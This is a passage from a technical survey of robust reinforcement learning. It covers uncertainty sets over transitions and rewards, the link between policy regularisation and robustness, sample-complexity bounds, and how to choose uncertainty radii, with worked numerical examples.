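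In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022) try to protect against changed parameters while training only at the nominal ones. They put the uncertainty set on the parameters of the transition function, use derivatives to estimate how much a small change could lower the value, and include that estimate as a penalty in the learning target, which is a form of regularisation. A model-free learner has no formula linking a parameter such as mass to the next state, so the method treats each observed next state as the centre of a narrow normal distribution and perturbs that distribution's parameters. In their preferred version, the set extends furthest in the directions to which the value is most sensitive.

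They added the penalty to SAC, a standard actor-critic method, and varied one physical parameter at a time. The table gives average returns over the tested range for selected cases.

| Task | Changed parameter | SAC | SAC with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | Pole mass | 155 | 193 |
| Walker, standing | Joint damping | 607 | 515 |
| Quadruped, walking | Shin length | 493 | 572 |
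| Quadruped, walking | Contact friction | 684 | 970 |

Among six methods, the penalised version had an average rank over four parameters of 1.25 on the cart-pole task, 1.25 on the quadruped and 2.25 on the walker. Plain SAC averaged 4.5, 5.25 and 2.5 on the same tasks. On the walker, the loss in the table is smaller than the reported uncertainty of either score.

Zhang and colleagues then moved policies from a simulator to a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, without further training, and ran 50 trials per method. Both methods had learned to stand and walk almost perfectly in simulation, but only the penalised policy stayed standing on the real robot. In the walking task, the ordinary policy barely moved its legs, while the penalised one bent and moved all four but still performed worse than in simulation. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining the penalty with other transfer techniques,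 including domain randomisation.

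## Reward uncertainty and regularised policies

Zhang and colleagues' penalty only approximates a worst case. For some uncertainty sets, a penalty equals the worst case exactly, so the learner can skip the inner minimisation. The simplest such problems have known transition probabilities and uncertain rewards.

### A penalty that equals the worst case

Suppose the rewards in state $s$ are $r_0(s,a)+x(a)$, where nature picks the vector $x$, with one entry per action, from a set $\mathcal R_s$. Nature picks separately in each state. For a policy $\pi$ and current values $V$, the worst-case update is

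$$\min_{x\in\mathcal R_s}\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Bigl(r_0(s,a)+x(a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')\Bigr).$$

Only the terms $\pi(a\mid s)\,x(a)$ depend on $x$, so this is the ordinary update minus the penalty

$$\Omega_s(\pi)=\max_{x\in\mathcal R_s}\sum_a-\pi(a\mid s)\,x(a).$$

This maximum is the support function of $\mathcal R_s$, evaluated at $-\pi(\cdot\mid s)$. An MDP with a penalty on the policy's action probabilities is called a regularised MDP. The robust and regularised updates agree for every $V$, so they have the same fixed point. This means every policy has the same value in both problems, and the same policy is best in both. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) proved this result in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*.

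If two actions both have a nominal reward of 1 and $\mathcal R_s$ is a Euclidean ball of radius 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 times the length of the vector of action probabilities. This length is 1 for a deterministic policy and 0.71 for a coin toss, so their worst-case rewards are 0.8 and about 0.86. The coin toss does better because the ball limits the combined change in the two rewards. In the worst case for the deterministic policy, the chosen action's reward falls by the full 0.2, while in the worst case for the coin toss, each reward falls by only 0.14.

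If the second action has a nominal reward of 0.9, the best policy chooses the first action with probability 0.69 and has a worst-case reward of 0.82. If the gap between the nominal rewards is at least 0.2, the best policy is deterministic. These results depend on the shared budget. If each reward could fall by 0.2 independently, every policy would lose 0.2, so the penalty would not affect which policy is best.

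Because the transitions stay nominal, the learner's samples come from the right distribution. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula, using only nominal transitions, for improving a reward-robust policy by gradient steps.

Grand-Clément explains that uncertain rewards are easier to handle than uncertain transitions because the return is linear in the rewards but depends on the transition probabilities through a matrix inverse. For any compact reward set, some stationary policy is therefore optimal, even if one unknown quantity affects the rewards in many states. If the set is a finite list of reward functions, a linear programme finds the policy.

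This result assumes that the policy cannot react to the rewards it receives. Suppose a single state has two actions, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, and the decision maker does not know which is better. With $\gamma=0.9$, choosing uniformly at random at every step guarantees an expected discounted return of 5. Choosing at random only on the first step, then using the observed reward to identify the better action and taking it from then on, guarantees 9.5. For convex reward sets, observing the rewards gives no such advantage.

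Uncertainty in both rewards and transitions can be much harder to handle. Grand-Clément shows that even evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard when rewards depend on the next state and the uncertainty set links them to the transition probabilities. Derman and colleagues avoid this by using rewards that depend only on the state and action, and by letting rewards and transitions vary independently.

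### The reward sets behind KL and entropy penalties

Many learning algorithms already penalise the KL divergence between the policy and a reference policy $\pi_0$, usually to stabilise training. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out the reward set that corresponds to such a penalty with weight $1/\beta$. If nature lowers the reward of action $a$ by $\Delta(a)$, the set contains every change that satisfies

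$$\sum_a\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{\beta\Delta(a)}\le1.$$

Since the exponential function is convex, the average of $\Delta$ under $\pi_0$ cannot be positive. Nature can therefore lower one action's reward only by raising another's. The worst change for a policy $\pi$ is

$$\Delta(a)=\frac1\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)},$$

which lowers the rewards of actions that $\pi$ favours more than the reference policy does.

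With one decision, rewards of 1 and 0.9, a uniform reference policy and $\beta=10$, the best policy chooses the first action with probability 0.73. Nature lowers the first reward by 0.038 and raises the second by 0.062, so both become 0.962 and the agent is indifferent between them. A smaller $\beta$ enlarges the set but lowers the value the policy can guarantee. Brekelmans and colleagues suggest that this view is particularly relevant when the learner is trained on people's preferences, because it then has only an uncertain estimate of the reward.

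Derman and colleagues describe the same penalty with a separate interval of reward changes for each action, which depends on the policy. For the example policy, the intervals allow only changes that raise the second reward by at least 0.062, so the resulting set excludes the nominal rewards. Brekelmans and colleagues' set is larger and includes the nominal rewards, and for a KL penalty it does not change with the policy. Both sets have the same worst case, but Derman and colleagues warn that approximate solvers might be too conservative with the larger one.

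An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability over actions, differs from a KL penalty towards the uniform policy only by a constant. Both give the same policy, but the constant changes the guarantee. In the example, the constant is $\tfrac1{10}\log2\approx0.069$, so the worst-case rewards under the entropy bonus are both about 1.031. Both exceed either nominal reward, so the nominal reward function is not in the set. Brekelmans and colleagues therefore recommend analysing robustness with the KL version.

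### Maximum-entropy learning

Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus at every step is called maximum-entropy learning, and SAC is a common example. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, used reward robustness to derive a result for changed transitions. They consider episodes of $T$ steps with positive rewards. The learner trains in the nominal environment with a different reward,

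$$\bar r(s,a)=\frac1T\log r(s,a)+\mathcal H(s'\mid s,a),$$

where the last term is the entropy of the next state. If $J$ is the maximum-entropy objective for this reward, the theorem gives $Te^J$ as a lower bound on the worst-case objective over a set of altered transition kernels. The learner needs to know how random each transition is to compute $\bar r$, unless the randomness is the same everywhere.

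The printed bound also seems to omit a term. In a one-step task with two equally likely actions that each give a reward of 1 and lead to a deterministic next state, $J=\log2$ and the bound is 2. But the reward is 1 under any transitions, and only 1.69 with the entropy bonus. Subtracting the set's radius $\varepsilon$ in the exponent, which gives $Te^{J-\varepsilon}$, restores a valid bound. For a fixed radius, higher entropy still improves the guarantee.

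Eysenbach and Levine note that their uncertainty set differs from the usual KL sets and that maximum-entropy learning may not be robust to those sets. They also find that robustness requires a relatively large entropy coefficient.

Eysenbach and Levine's experiments give a plausible reason for the robustness. On a simulated task of pushing a puck to a goal, SAC learned many routes, while TD3, a standard method with a deterministic policy, always used the same one. With an obstacle added, some of SAC's routes still worked. In another task, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search algorithm moved the hole to the most harmful position it could find. Both kinds of policy succeeded nearly every time when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded, and at larger displacements neither did.

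On the tasks with altered body masses that Tessler and colleagues had used, maximum-entropy learning with a large entropy coefficient did at least as well as the two action-robust methods, without training an adversary. It also did better in a test with adversarial rewards, but that result is less informative because the worst-case reward in that test is $r-\log\pi$, which maximum-entropy learning already maximises.

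### When the transitions change

Derman and colleagues mainly criticise policy regularisation because it accounts for uncertain rewards but not uncertain transitions. Suppose a policy has the same action probabilities in two states. The possible next states have values of 10 or 0 from the first state, and all have a value of 5 from the second. Shifting 0.1 of the transition probability from next states with value 10 to those with value 0 lowers the expected value by 1 in the first state, while shifting it between next states has no effect in the second. A penalty that depends only on the action probabilities is the same in both states, so it does not reflect this difference.

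The penalty therefore has to depend on the values as well. Let nature change the next-state probabilities in a state by a table of numbers with Euclidean length at most $\alpha^P$, and the rewards by a vector of length at most $\alpha^r$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the worst case subtracts

$$\|\pi(\cdot\mid s)\|\,\bigl(\alpha^r+\gamma\,\alpha^P\|V\|\bigr).$$

Derman and colleagues call the resulting problem a twice regularised MDP, because the penalty depends on both the policy and the values.

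The formula does not require the altered probabilities to sum to one, so it is more pessimistic than a ball of valid distributions. In the running example, with next states worth 10, 5 and 0, the penalty at a radius of 0.1 is 1.12. Adding 100 to every value raises the penalty to 18.2, although the differences between states stay the same, so the penalty depends on where the designer sets the zero of the reward scale.

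The theory also restricts the radius in two ways. First, $\alpha^P$ must be below $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt S)$ for the update to be a contraction. With 10,000 states and a discount factor of 0.99, that is about 0.0001. The second limit, which ensures that higher values never produce a lower update, is a minimum over pairs of nonnegative unit vectors. This minimum equals the smallest next-state probability for any action in the state, although Derman and colleagues say that its meaning is unclear. If any next state is impossible, as in almost every grid world, the condition allows no transition uncertainty.

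### Faster updates, but often the same policy

Derman and colleagues compared the twice regularised method with ordinary methods and with robust methods that solve an optimisation problem at each update.

| Computation | Ordinary | Twice regularised | Robust with a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating a policy on a 5 × 5 grid | 0.008 s | 0.02 s | 54.8 s |
| Finding the best policy on that grid | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 118.6 s |
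| One Q-learning update on a 10 × 10 grid | 1.2 µs | 7.7 µs | 30 ms |
| One neural-network update on Cartpole | 0.25 ms | 0.83 ms | 7.7 ms |

The regularised updates take little compute, but the general-purpose solver they are compared with is a weak baseline. The solver took 67 iterations to find the best policy, at about 1.8 seconds per iteration for 25 states, whereas Ho and colleagues' specialised code updates much larger problems in a fraction of a second. Much of the speed-up therefore comes from replacing a general-purpose solver with a formula.

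The model-free version is Q-learning with $\alpha^r+\gamma\alpha^P\|V\|$ subtracted from each target. With a neural network, the learner estimates $\|V\|$ from random batches of past states and smooths the estimate over time. Derman and colleagues tested the tabular version on a rover that crosses a grid with rocks, and they increased the chance that it moves in a random direction. They tested the network version on Cartpole, Acrobot and Mountaincar, and changed physical parameters such as gravity. In most tests the regularised and robust methods performed similarly, and both did better than ordinary learning. All three did about equally well when the mass of Cartpole's pole changed.

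The theory does not explain these gains. The learning experiments used one radius for all state-action pairs, so the penalty is again a constant deduction. In Acrobot and Mountaincar, each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, so the quickest route remains the best. In Cartpole, each step that keeps the pole up gives a reward of 1, so the best policy also stays the same as long as the deduction is below 1. The gains probably come from an effect on training. In Mountaincar, the regularised method outperformed both alternatives even in the unchanged simulator.

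### Correcting the policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods improve a policy directly by following the gradient of its return. This gradient weights each state by its expected discounted number of visits. For a robust policy, these must be visits under the worst-case transition kernel, which the learner never observes.

Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, derive those visits from nominal ones for $\ell_p$-norm balls. They require the changes in each row to sum to zero, which removes the dependence on the zero of the reward scale. The worst kernel then has the rank-one form described earlier, with one pattern $u$ subtracted in different amounts from every row. The pattern is positive for high-value states and negative for low-value ones. Because of this simple structure, the worst-case visits have a closed form:

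$$d_{\text{worst}}=d_0-\gamma\,\frac{\langle d_0,\beta^\pi\rangle}{1+\gamma\langle d_u,\beta^\pi\rangle}\,d_u.$$

Here $d_0$ contains the nominal visits from the real starting distribution, and $d_u$ contains the visits that would result from "starting" with the weights in $u$. The vector $\beta^\pi$ gives the policy's average radius in each state, and angle brackets denote a sum of products over states.

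Suppose a process moves to a good or a bad state with equal probability at every step, including the first, and only the good state gives a reward. At $\gamma=0.9$, each state has five expected discounted visits. A Euclidean radius of 0.1 lowers the probability of the good state from 0.5 to 0.43 at every step after the first. The formula gives 4.36 visits to the good state and 5.64 to the bad one, which matches a direct calculation.

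Kumar and colleagues timed the method on random MDPs with 10 to 500 states. For $\ell_1$ balls, an update took 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as an ordinary policy-gradient update, compared with 77 to 5,343 times for a version that uses linear programming. The experiments measured only running time, so they do not show whether the resulting policies perform better when the transitions change.

Estimating the correction without a model is also difficult, because no process can start in a state with negative probability. A simulator with resets could estimate the positive and negative parts of $d_u$ separately. But $u$ depends on the robust values, and the formula divides one estimate by another, which introduces bias. Kumar and colleagues mention importance sampling, which reweights existing data, but leave its bias and variance to future work. They also leave open whether the method extends to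 f-divergence sets. The worst kernel in a KL ball, for example, generally lacks the single pattern the formula requires.

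## When the data never show the worst case

All the learning methods above reconstruct the worst case from samples of the nominal model. This can work only if the samples cover the states that matter in the worst case. A generative model guarantees this coverage, so assuming one lets us study how much data robustness requires, separately from the data needed for exploration.

### The price of robustness with a simulator

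Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, settled the matter for total variation balls. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their model-based method finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the robust optimum from

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\rho\}\,\epsilon^2}$$

samples, and no algorithm can do better in general. An ordinary MDP needs $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$. Robustness of this kind therefore never costs extra data, and at $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.1$ it needs ten times less.

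As in Jiao and Li's bound, fewer samples are needed because robust values span a narrow range. With rewards between 0 and 1, that range is at most $1/(1-\gamma(1-\rho))$. In Shi and colleagues' proof, the number of samples grows as this range divided by $(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2$, so narrowing the range from $1/(1-\gamma)$ to about $1/\rho$ changes the ordinary rate to the robust one.

Chi-square balls behave differently. The same method needs at most

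$$\frac{SA(1+\rho)}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2}$$

samples, and at a radius of about 1 every algorithm needs that many. That is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the ordinary requirement, or 100 times as many at $\gamma=0.99$.

An example with one rare outcome shows why a chi-square set can require more samples than a total variation set. Suppose a bad next state has a nominal probability of 0.01, which the learner estimates from 10,000 samples with a standard error of 0.001. Under total variation with radius 0.1, nature raises the probability to 0.11 by adding a constant, so the standard error stays at 0.001. Under chi-square with the same radius, the worst-case probability is $p+\sqrt{\rho\,p(1-p)}$, or about 0.041. The square root is steep near zero, so the standard error grows to about 0.0025, and matching the precision of the ordinary estimate takes about 6.5 times as many samples.

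For KL balls, the best bounds date from November 2026. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, show that very small balls cost no more than an ordinary MDP. For radii up to 1, their upper bound is the ordinary rate times

$$1+\min\Bigl\{e^{\rho/p_{\min}},\frac{\sqrt\rho}{p_{\min}}\Bigr\}+\frac{\sqrt\rho}{1-\gamma},$$

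where $p_{\min}$ is again the smallest nonzero transition probability. The table compares the sets at $\gamma=0.99$, a radius of 0.1 and $p_{\min}=0.1$. It omits constants, so only large differences mean anything, and equal radii still do not mean equal protection.

| Problem | Samples needed, as a multiple of $SA/\epsilon^2$ |
|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | 1 million |
| Total variation | 100,000 |
| Chi-square | between 7 million and 110 million |
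| KL | between 11 million and 35 million |

Rare transitions increase the number of samples needed to estimate a KL ball. If a next state has a probability of one in a thousand, a learner that draws 500 samples has about a 60% chance of never seeing it. Every distribution in the estimated ball then gives that state zero probability, although the true ball includes distributions that make it far more likely.

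Very large KL balls are an exception. Once the radius reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, which is 2.30 in the running example, nature can send the process to any possible next state with certainty, so the exact probabilities no longer matter. The learner only has to see each possible next state once, which takes about $SA/p_{\min}$ samples however small $\epsilon$ is.

Large KL balls cause another problem when the goal is the long-run average reward. In the running example, a radius above 0.105 lets nature delete a transition that has probability 0.1, and such deletions can permanently cut off part of the state space. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and Si, 2026) therefore limits the radius for KL and related divergences, but allows any positive radius for total variation and Wasserstein balls. Its bound for learning a policy grows as $p_{\min}^{-2}$.

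### A state the learner never visits

Without a generative model, a learner can learn about a state only by reaching it. The usual measure of performance in this setting is regret, the sum over episodes of the difference between the robust value of the best policy and that of the policy the learner used. If the learner improves steadily, its regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes $K$.

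*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-state example in which a learner cannot find the best robust policy from training data. Each episode has three steps and starts in the good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, while the bad state gives no reward. From the bad state, one action leads back to the good state with probability $p$ and the other with a lower probability $q$. The process never leaves the good state in training, so the learner cannot find out which action is which.

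Under a total variation ball of radius $\rho$, nature moves the process from the good state to the bad one with probability $\rho$, so the choice of action in the bad state matters. With $\rho=0.1$, $p=0.9$ and $q=0.1$, the right action gives a robust value of 2.79 and the wrong one 2.71. Training episodes contain no information about which is right, so a learner can only guess, and it loses 0.04 per episode on average over the two possibilities. Its guesses never improve, and after a million episodes its regret is 40,000. By linking such blocks together, Lu and colleagues obtain regret of order $\rho HK$ over $K$ episodes of length $H$. With a generative model, a few dozen queries in the bad state would be enough to identify the right action.

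The same difficulty arises when the bad state is reachable but very unlikely. If the good state leads to it with probability $2^{-H}$, then at $H=50$ the learner needs about $10^{15}$ steps to see it once. Adding a little randomness to the simulator therefore does not solve the problem. Lu and colleagues also report an error in an earlier proof by Dong and colleagues, who had claimed sublinear regret when every transition is possible in training.

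### When the worst state is worth nothing

The example is hard because a good action in the bad state can still earn reward. Lu and colleagues make learning possible with the vanishing-minimal-value assumption, which says that the lowest optimal robust value across all states is zero. Problems with a fail state, like the one in Panaganti and colleagues' offline method, satisfy this assumption, but so do some problems without one. For example, a state may lead to reward only with a small probability, which nature can reduce to zero.

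Nature now moves probability to a state where every policy earns nothing, so the learner loses nothing by never having seen it. The assumption also takes care of states that are merely rare. If the lowest value is zero, then

$$\min_{p:\,\mathrm{TV}(p,p^0)\le\rho}\mathbb E_p[V]=(1-\rho)\min_{p:\,p(s')\le p^0(s')/(1-\rho)}\mathbb E_p[V].$$

In the running example at $\rho=0.1$, the set on the right lets no probability rise by more than 11 per cent. Its worst distribution is about 0.667, 0.222 and 0.111, with a mean of 7.78, and multiplying by 0.9 gives 7.0, as before. Over many steps, the chance of reaching a rare state can grow by a factor of $1/(1-\rho)$ per step, but the factor of $1-\rho$ in front shrinks the value of what happens there at the same rate. A state that training seldom reaches therefore matters no more than it would in an ordinary problem.

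Their algorithm, OPROVI-TV, estimates the transitions from counts. It adds a bonus to the value of actions it has rarely tried, plans robustly with these optimistic values, and follows the resulting policy for one episode. It needs about

$$\min\{H,1/\rho\}\,\frac{H^2SA}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes, which has the same form as the rate with a generative model, with $H$ in place of $1/(1-\gamma)$. (One counts episodes and the other single transitions.)

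One can also start from the set on the right-hand side and forbid large increases in any probability. Such a ratio-bounded set never gives probability to new states. Lu and colleagues solve the resulting problem by adding an imaginary fail state and running the same algorithm, but their proof requires the discount factor to be at most $1-\rho$. At $\gamma=0.99$, this means no probability may rise by more than about one per cent, the same limit that Roy and colleagues' convergence condition imposed. In the running example, the worst-case mean would be 7.98 instead of 8.

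The practical example is inventory control. A shop holds up to $I$ units, can owe customers up to $B$ units, and orders up to $Q$ units per period. Each period it pays for ordering, storage and unmet demand. Nature may shift the demand distribution by up to $\rho$ in total variation. This shifts the distribution of next period's stock by at most $\rho$, because for a given stock and order, each level of demand leads to only one stock level. If the backlog exceeds $B$, the shop enters a fail state and earns nothing for the rest of the episode.

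The fail state makes the theorem apply, but it is a modelling choice. A real shop can recover from a large backlog, but under this model the learner has no reason to work out how. The guarantee also requires a lot of data. With $I=100$, $B=20$, $Q=50$, $H=50$ and $\rho=0.1$, learning a policy within 0.2 of the optimum takes nearly four billion episodes, before constants and logarithms are included. Much of that number comes from treating every combination of stock and order separately. If demand does not depend on either, each observed demand provides information about all the combinations.

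### Long corridors under chi-square and KL

KL and chi-square balls exclude states with zero nominal probability, so the two-state example does not apply to them. Ghosh and colleagues also describe these sets as unaffected by rarely visited states. Their online algorithm resembles OPROVI-TV but uses a bonus suited to each divergence. For chi-square, they bound the number of samples by order $H^5(1+\rho)SA/\epsilon^2$, without assuming a fail state or any condition on how well training covers the state space.

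*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. It defines the visitation ratio $C_{\mathrm{vr}}$ as the largest value, over all states, of how often the process reaches a state in the worst case divided by how often it does so in training. The paper proves that regret must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{vr}}K}$, and that learning can take exponentially long if the ratio is unbounded. Its algorithm, ORBIT, matches this dependence on $C_{\mathrm{vr}}$ and $K$ for total variation, KL and chi-square. In a simulated problem, the learned policies got worse as the ratio rose.

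A simple example supports He and colleagues. In a corridor, a fair coin decides, 20 times in a row, whether the process moves on or drops into a safe state that gives a reward of 1 per step. At the end are two doors, one leading to the safe state and the other to a state that never gives a reward. A chi-square ball of radius 1 around a fair coin includes a coin that always lands the same way, so nature can send the process to the doors every time. In training, the process reaches them about once in a million episodes, a wait that doubles with each extra toss, and until then the learner has to guess which door is safe.

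No single transition here is rare, but the difficulty builds up over many steps, even when the radius is small. With a ball of radius $\rho$, nature can make any outcome with nominal probability $1/(1+\rho)$ certain, so at $\rho=0.1$ a corridor of 145 steps has the same effect. A bound that is polynomial in the horizon and ignores coverage therefore cannot hold for every nominal model, and Ghosh and colleagues' chi-square result needs an extra condition. The example behind their lower bound does not show this problem, because the process reaches its critical state in half of all training episodes.

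Their KL bound does not conflict with the corridor, since it contains factors of $e^{2H^2}$ and $1/p_{\min}$. It is of no practical use for long episodes, because the exponential factor is already $e^{3200}$ at $H=40$, one of the lengths in their Frozen Lake experiments. Averaged over ten runs, the algorithm still had lower robust regret than ORBIT and a standard non-robust method, both there and in a gambling game. So the bound is little help in predicting how the algorithm behaves on such tasks.

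Fail states help with total variation balls but not with KL or chi-square balls. Under total variation, nature always moves probability to the same worthless state, whereas under the other two divergences it can only reweight outcomes that already have positive probability. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) keeps this distinction in the multi-agent setting, assuming fail states for total variation and a bounded visitation ratio for the other divergences.

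### What a log must contain

An offline learner cannot explore, so theorems for this setting assume that the log already covers the right states. The simplest condition is that every state-action pair makes up at least a share $\mu_{\min}$ of the data. Shi and colleagues show that $1/\mu_{\min}$ then replaces $SA$ in their bounds.

A weaker condition considers only the best robust policy. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2022) measures coverage at each step by

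$$\max_{s,\,a,\,P\in\mathcal P}\frac{\min\{d^{\star,P}(s,a),\,1/S\}}{d^{b}(s,a)}.$$

Here $d^{\star,P}(s,a)$ is the probability that the best robust policy visits the pair under kernel $P$, and $d^b(s,a)$ is the pair's share of the log. The cap of $1/S$ means that a pair the policy visits very often need not be equally common in the log. In the two-state example with $\rho=0.1$, nature sends the process to the bad state with probability 0.1. If the right action in that state makes up 5 per cent of the log, the pair contributes a ratio of 2. If the log never contains that pair, the ratio is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

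A hospital with a log of past treatments could not easily check this condition. The ratio depends on where patients would end up under the worst kernel and the best robust policy, both of which are unknown. If the log leaves out some kind of patient, the hospital also cannot tell from it how much such patients would matter elsewhere.

### Limits that remain with a stored model

Storing a transition table does not help in the two-state example, because the rows for the bad state stay empty. Lu and colleagues' lower bound applies to every algorithm, as do the bounds based on the visitation ratio. The model-free methods for a single trajectory avoid the issue by assuming that the data keep visiting every state-action pair. Their bounds contain $1/\mu_{\min}$, which is infinite in the two-state example and about $10^{15}$ in the version with probability $2^{-50}$.

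Some of the extra samples that rare transitions require under KL are also unavoidable. At $\gamma=0.99$ and radius 0.1, Wang and colleagues' lower bound grows in proportion to $1/p_{\min}$ once $p_{\min}$ falls below about one in 110,000. The third and sixth powers of $1/p_{\min}$ in some model-free bounds come from the algorithms and their proofs. Wang and colleagues expect their analysis could tighten those bounds too.

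Model-free methods lag furthest behind model-based ones in exploration. OPROVI-TV, ORBIT and the algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues all store transition counts. Ghosh and colleagues accept the extra memory use because they consider model-free estimates of the worst case either biased or extremely wasteful of samples.

The two-state example is still a problem for contamination sets, because nature can still jump to the bad state. Action perturbation avoids the problem because a learner can try the adversary's actions itself, as in Liu and colleagues' model-free variant. But no action in the example leads from the good state to the bad one, so the resulting policy has no protection against that jump.

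## Whether the set contains the changes that matter

The sample bounds for robust learning all take the uncertainty set as given. In deployment, the guarantee holds only if the real transition probabilities lie inside that set. If the set also contains many impossible models, the policy becomes needlessly cautious. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) objects that robust methods require the learner to choose a set in advance, which takes some knowledge of what will change or by how much.

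### Choosing the radius

A planner can derive the radius from data. Suppose a learner has recorded $n$ next states for every state-action pair. A concentration inequality limits how far the observed frequencies are likely to be from the true probabilities, and adding up the chances of error over all pairs gives a statement about the whole table. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every true row lies within total variation

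$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{SA\,(2^S-2)}{\delta}}$$

of the observed one. With the same probability, the worst-case value over these balls is a valid lower bound on the policy's real value, whatever the true kernel is. The term $2^S$ appears because the bound covers errors in the probability of every possible group of next states.

For a single row with three possible next states, the radius at 95 per cent confidence is about 0.155 after 100 observations. With 10,000 states and 10 actions, a radius of 0.1 requires about 347,000 observations of every state-action pair, or 35 billion observations. *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2018) calls this growth with the number of states an important limitation. Knowing the structure of the problem greatly reduces the number of observations needed. If the planner knows that each action leads to one of four neighbouring states,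 $2^S$ becomes $2^4$, and about 860 observations per pair are enough.

The 2018 paper proposes Bayesian credible sets as an alternative. The planner starts with a prior distribution over the transition probabilities and updates it with the data. *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2019) gives an algorithm that handles one state-action pair at a time:

1. Draw many possible rows of probabilities from the updated distribution.
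2. Use their mean as the centre of the ball.
3. Measure how far each draw lies from the centre.
4. Choose the smallest radius that contains the required share of the draws.

The algorithm also works with weighted norms, which charge more for changing the probability of some next states than of others.

Suppose that of 100 observed transitions, 70 lead to a state worth 10, 20 to a state worth 5 and 10 to a state worth 0. With a flat prior, the 95 per cent credible set has a radius of about 0.09, compared with 0.155 for the confidence region. The smaller ball lowers the worst-case mean by about 0.9 and the larger one by about 1.5. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) reports that credible sets can be much less conservative when the prior is informative, though they take more computation. A flat prior contains hardly any information, so the gain in this example comes mostly from using a calculation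 for the observed data instead of a bound that must hold for every possible row.

A 95 per cent confidence region contains the true transition probabilities in at least 95 per cent of repeated data sets, whatever those probabilities are, whereas a 95 per cent credible set contains them with 95 per cent probability given the data and the prior. If the prior rules out breakdowns, the credible set will exclude them too.

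Practitioners often tune the radius instead, as Roy and colleagues did by cross-validation and Panaganti and colleagues by grid search. They train policies at several radii, test them, and keep the best. If the tests use held-out environments that resemble the real one, this can account for changes absent from the training data. The resulting guarantee is statistical. If a policy succeeds in all of 30 independently drawn environments, one can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in at most about 10 per cent of environments of that kind. This guarantee holds for a policy fixed before the test, and it is weaker for a policy chosen as the best of several on the same 30 environments. It also does not bound how badly the policy performs in the worst environment.

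### Sampling error and a changed environment

Confidence regions and credible sets account only for sampling error, so a large simulated data set can give a very small ball around the wrong probabilities.

Suppose the simulator's true probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the real ones are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The total variation distance between them is 0.2. After 30 simulated transitions, the 95 per cent radius is 0.28, so the ball usually contains the real probabilities, though only by luck. After 10,000 transitions, the radius is about 0.015. The planner then computes a worst-case mean of about 7.85, but the policy's real mean is 6.

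*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) prefers divergence and Wasserstein balls to older norm and interval sets, partly because they fit statistical uncertainty better. That advantage does not help when the simulator is wrong, and the radius then has to come from engineering tolerances, measurements of the real system, or judgement. If a planner can get a few hundred real transitions per row, they may be more useful than a million simulated ones, because the planner can then centre the ball on the real process.

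Defining the set over physical parameters still requires choosing its size. Zhang and colleagues, who use such a set, warn that a large fixed norm ball can make the policy too conservative and a small one can leave it vulnerable.

### Parameters that cannot occur together

A rectangular set can contain impossible combinations of rows even when the range for each row is well chosen. Suppose a cart moves between a good position, where the reward is 1 per step, and a bad position, where the reward is 0. At each step the cart stays where it is with probability $p$ and otherwise slides to the other position. Friction determines $p$, which is the same in both positions and lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8.

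With a discount factor of 0.9 and a start in the good position, the worst level of friction gives $p=0.2$ and a value of 5.32. A rectangular set lets nature choose $p=0.2$ in the good position and $p=0.8$ in the bad one, which no single level of friction can produce. The cart then slides out of the good position easily and gets stuck in the bad one, which lowers the value to 2.80.

This can change the decision. If the owner could sell the cart at the start for a payment worth 4, a rectangular planner would sell. The owner would lose at least 1.32 by doing so.

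The effect can grow with the number of rows that share a cause. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* compares a ball that limits the total change in the whole table with the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set containing it. The rectangular set has a volume larger by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of state-action pairs. Most of the extra volume lies near the corners, where many rows have large errors at once.

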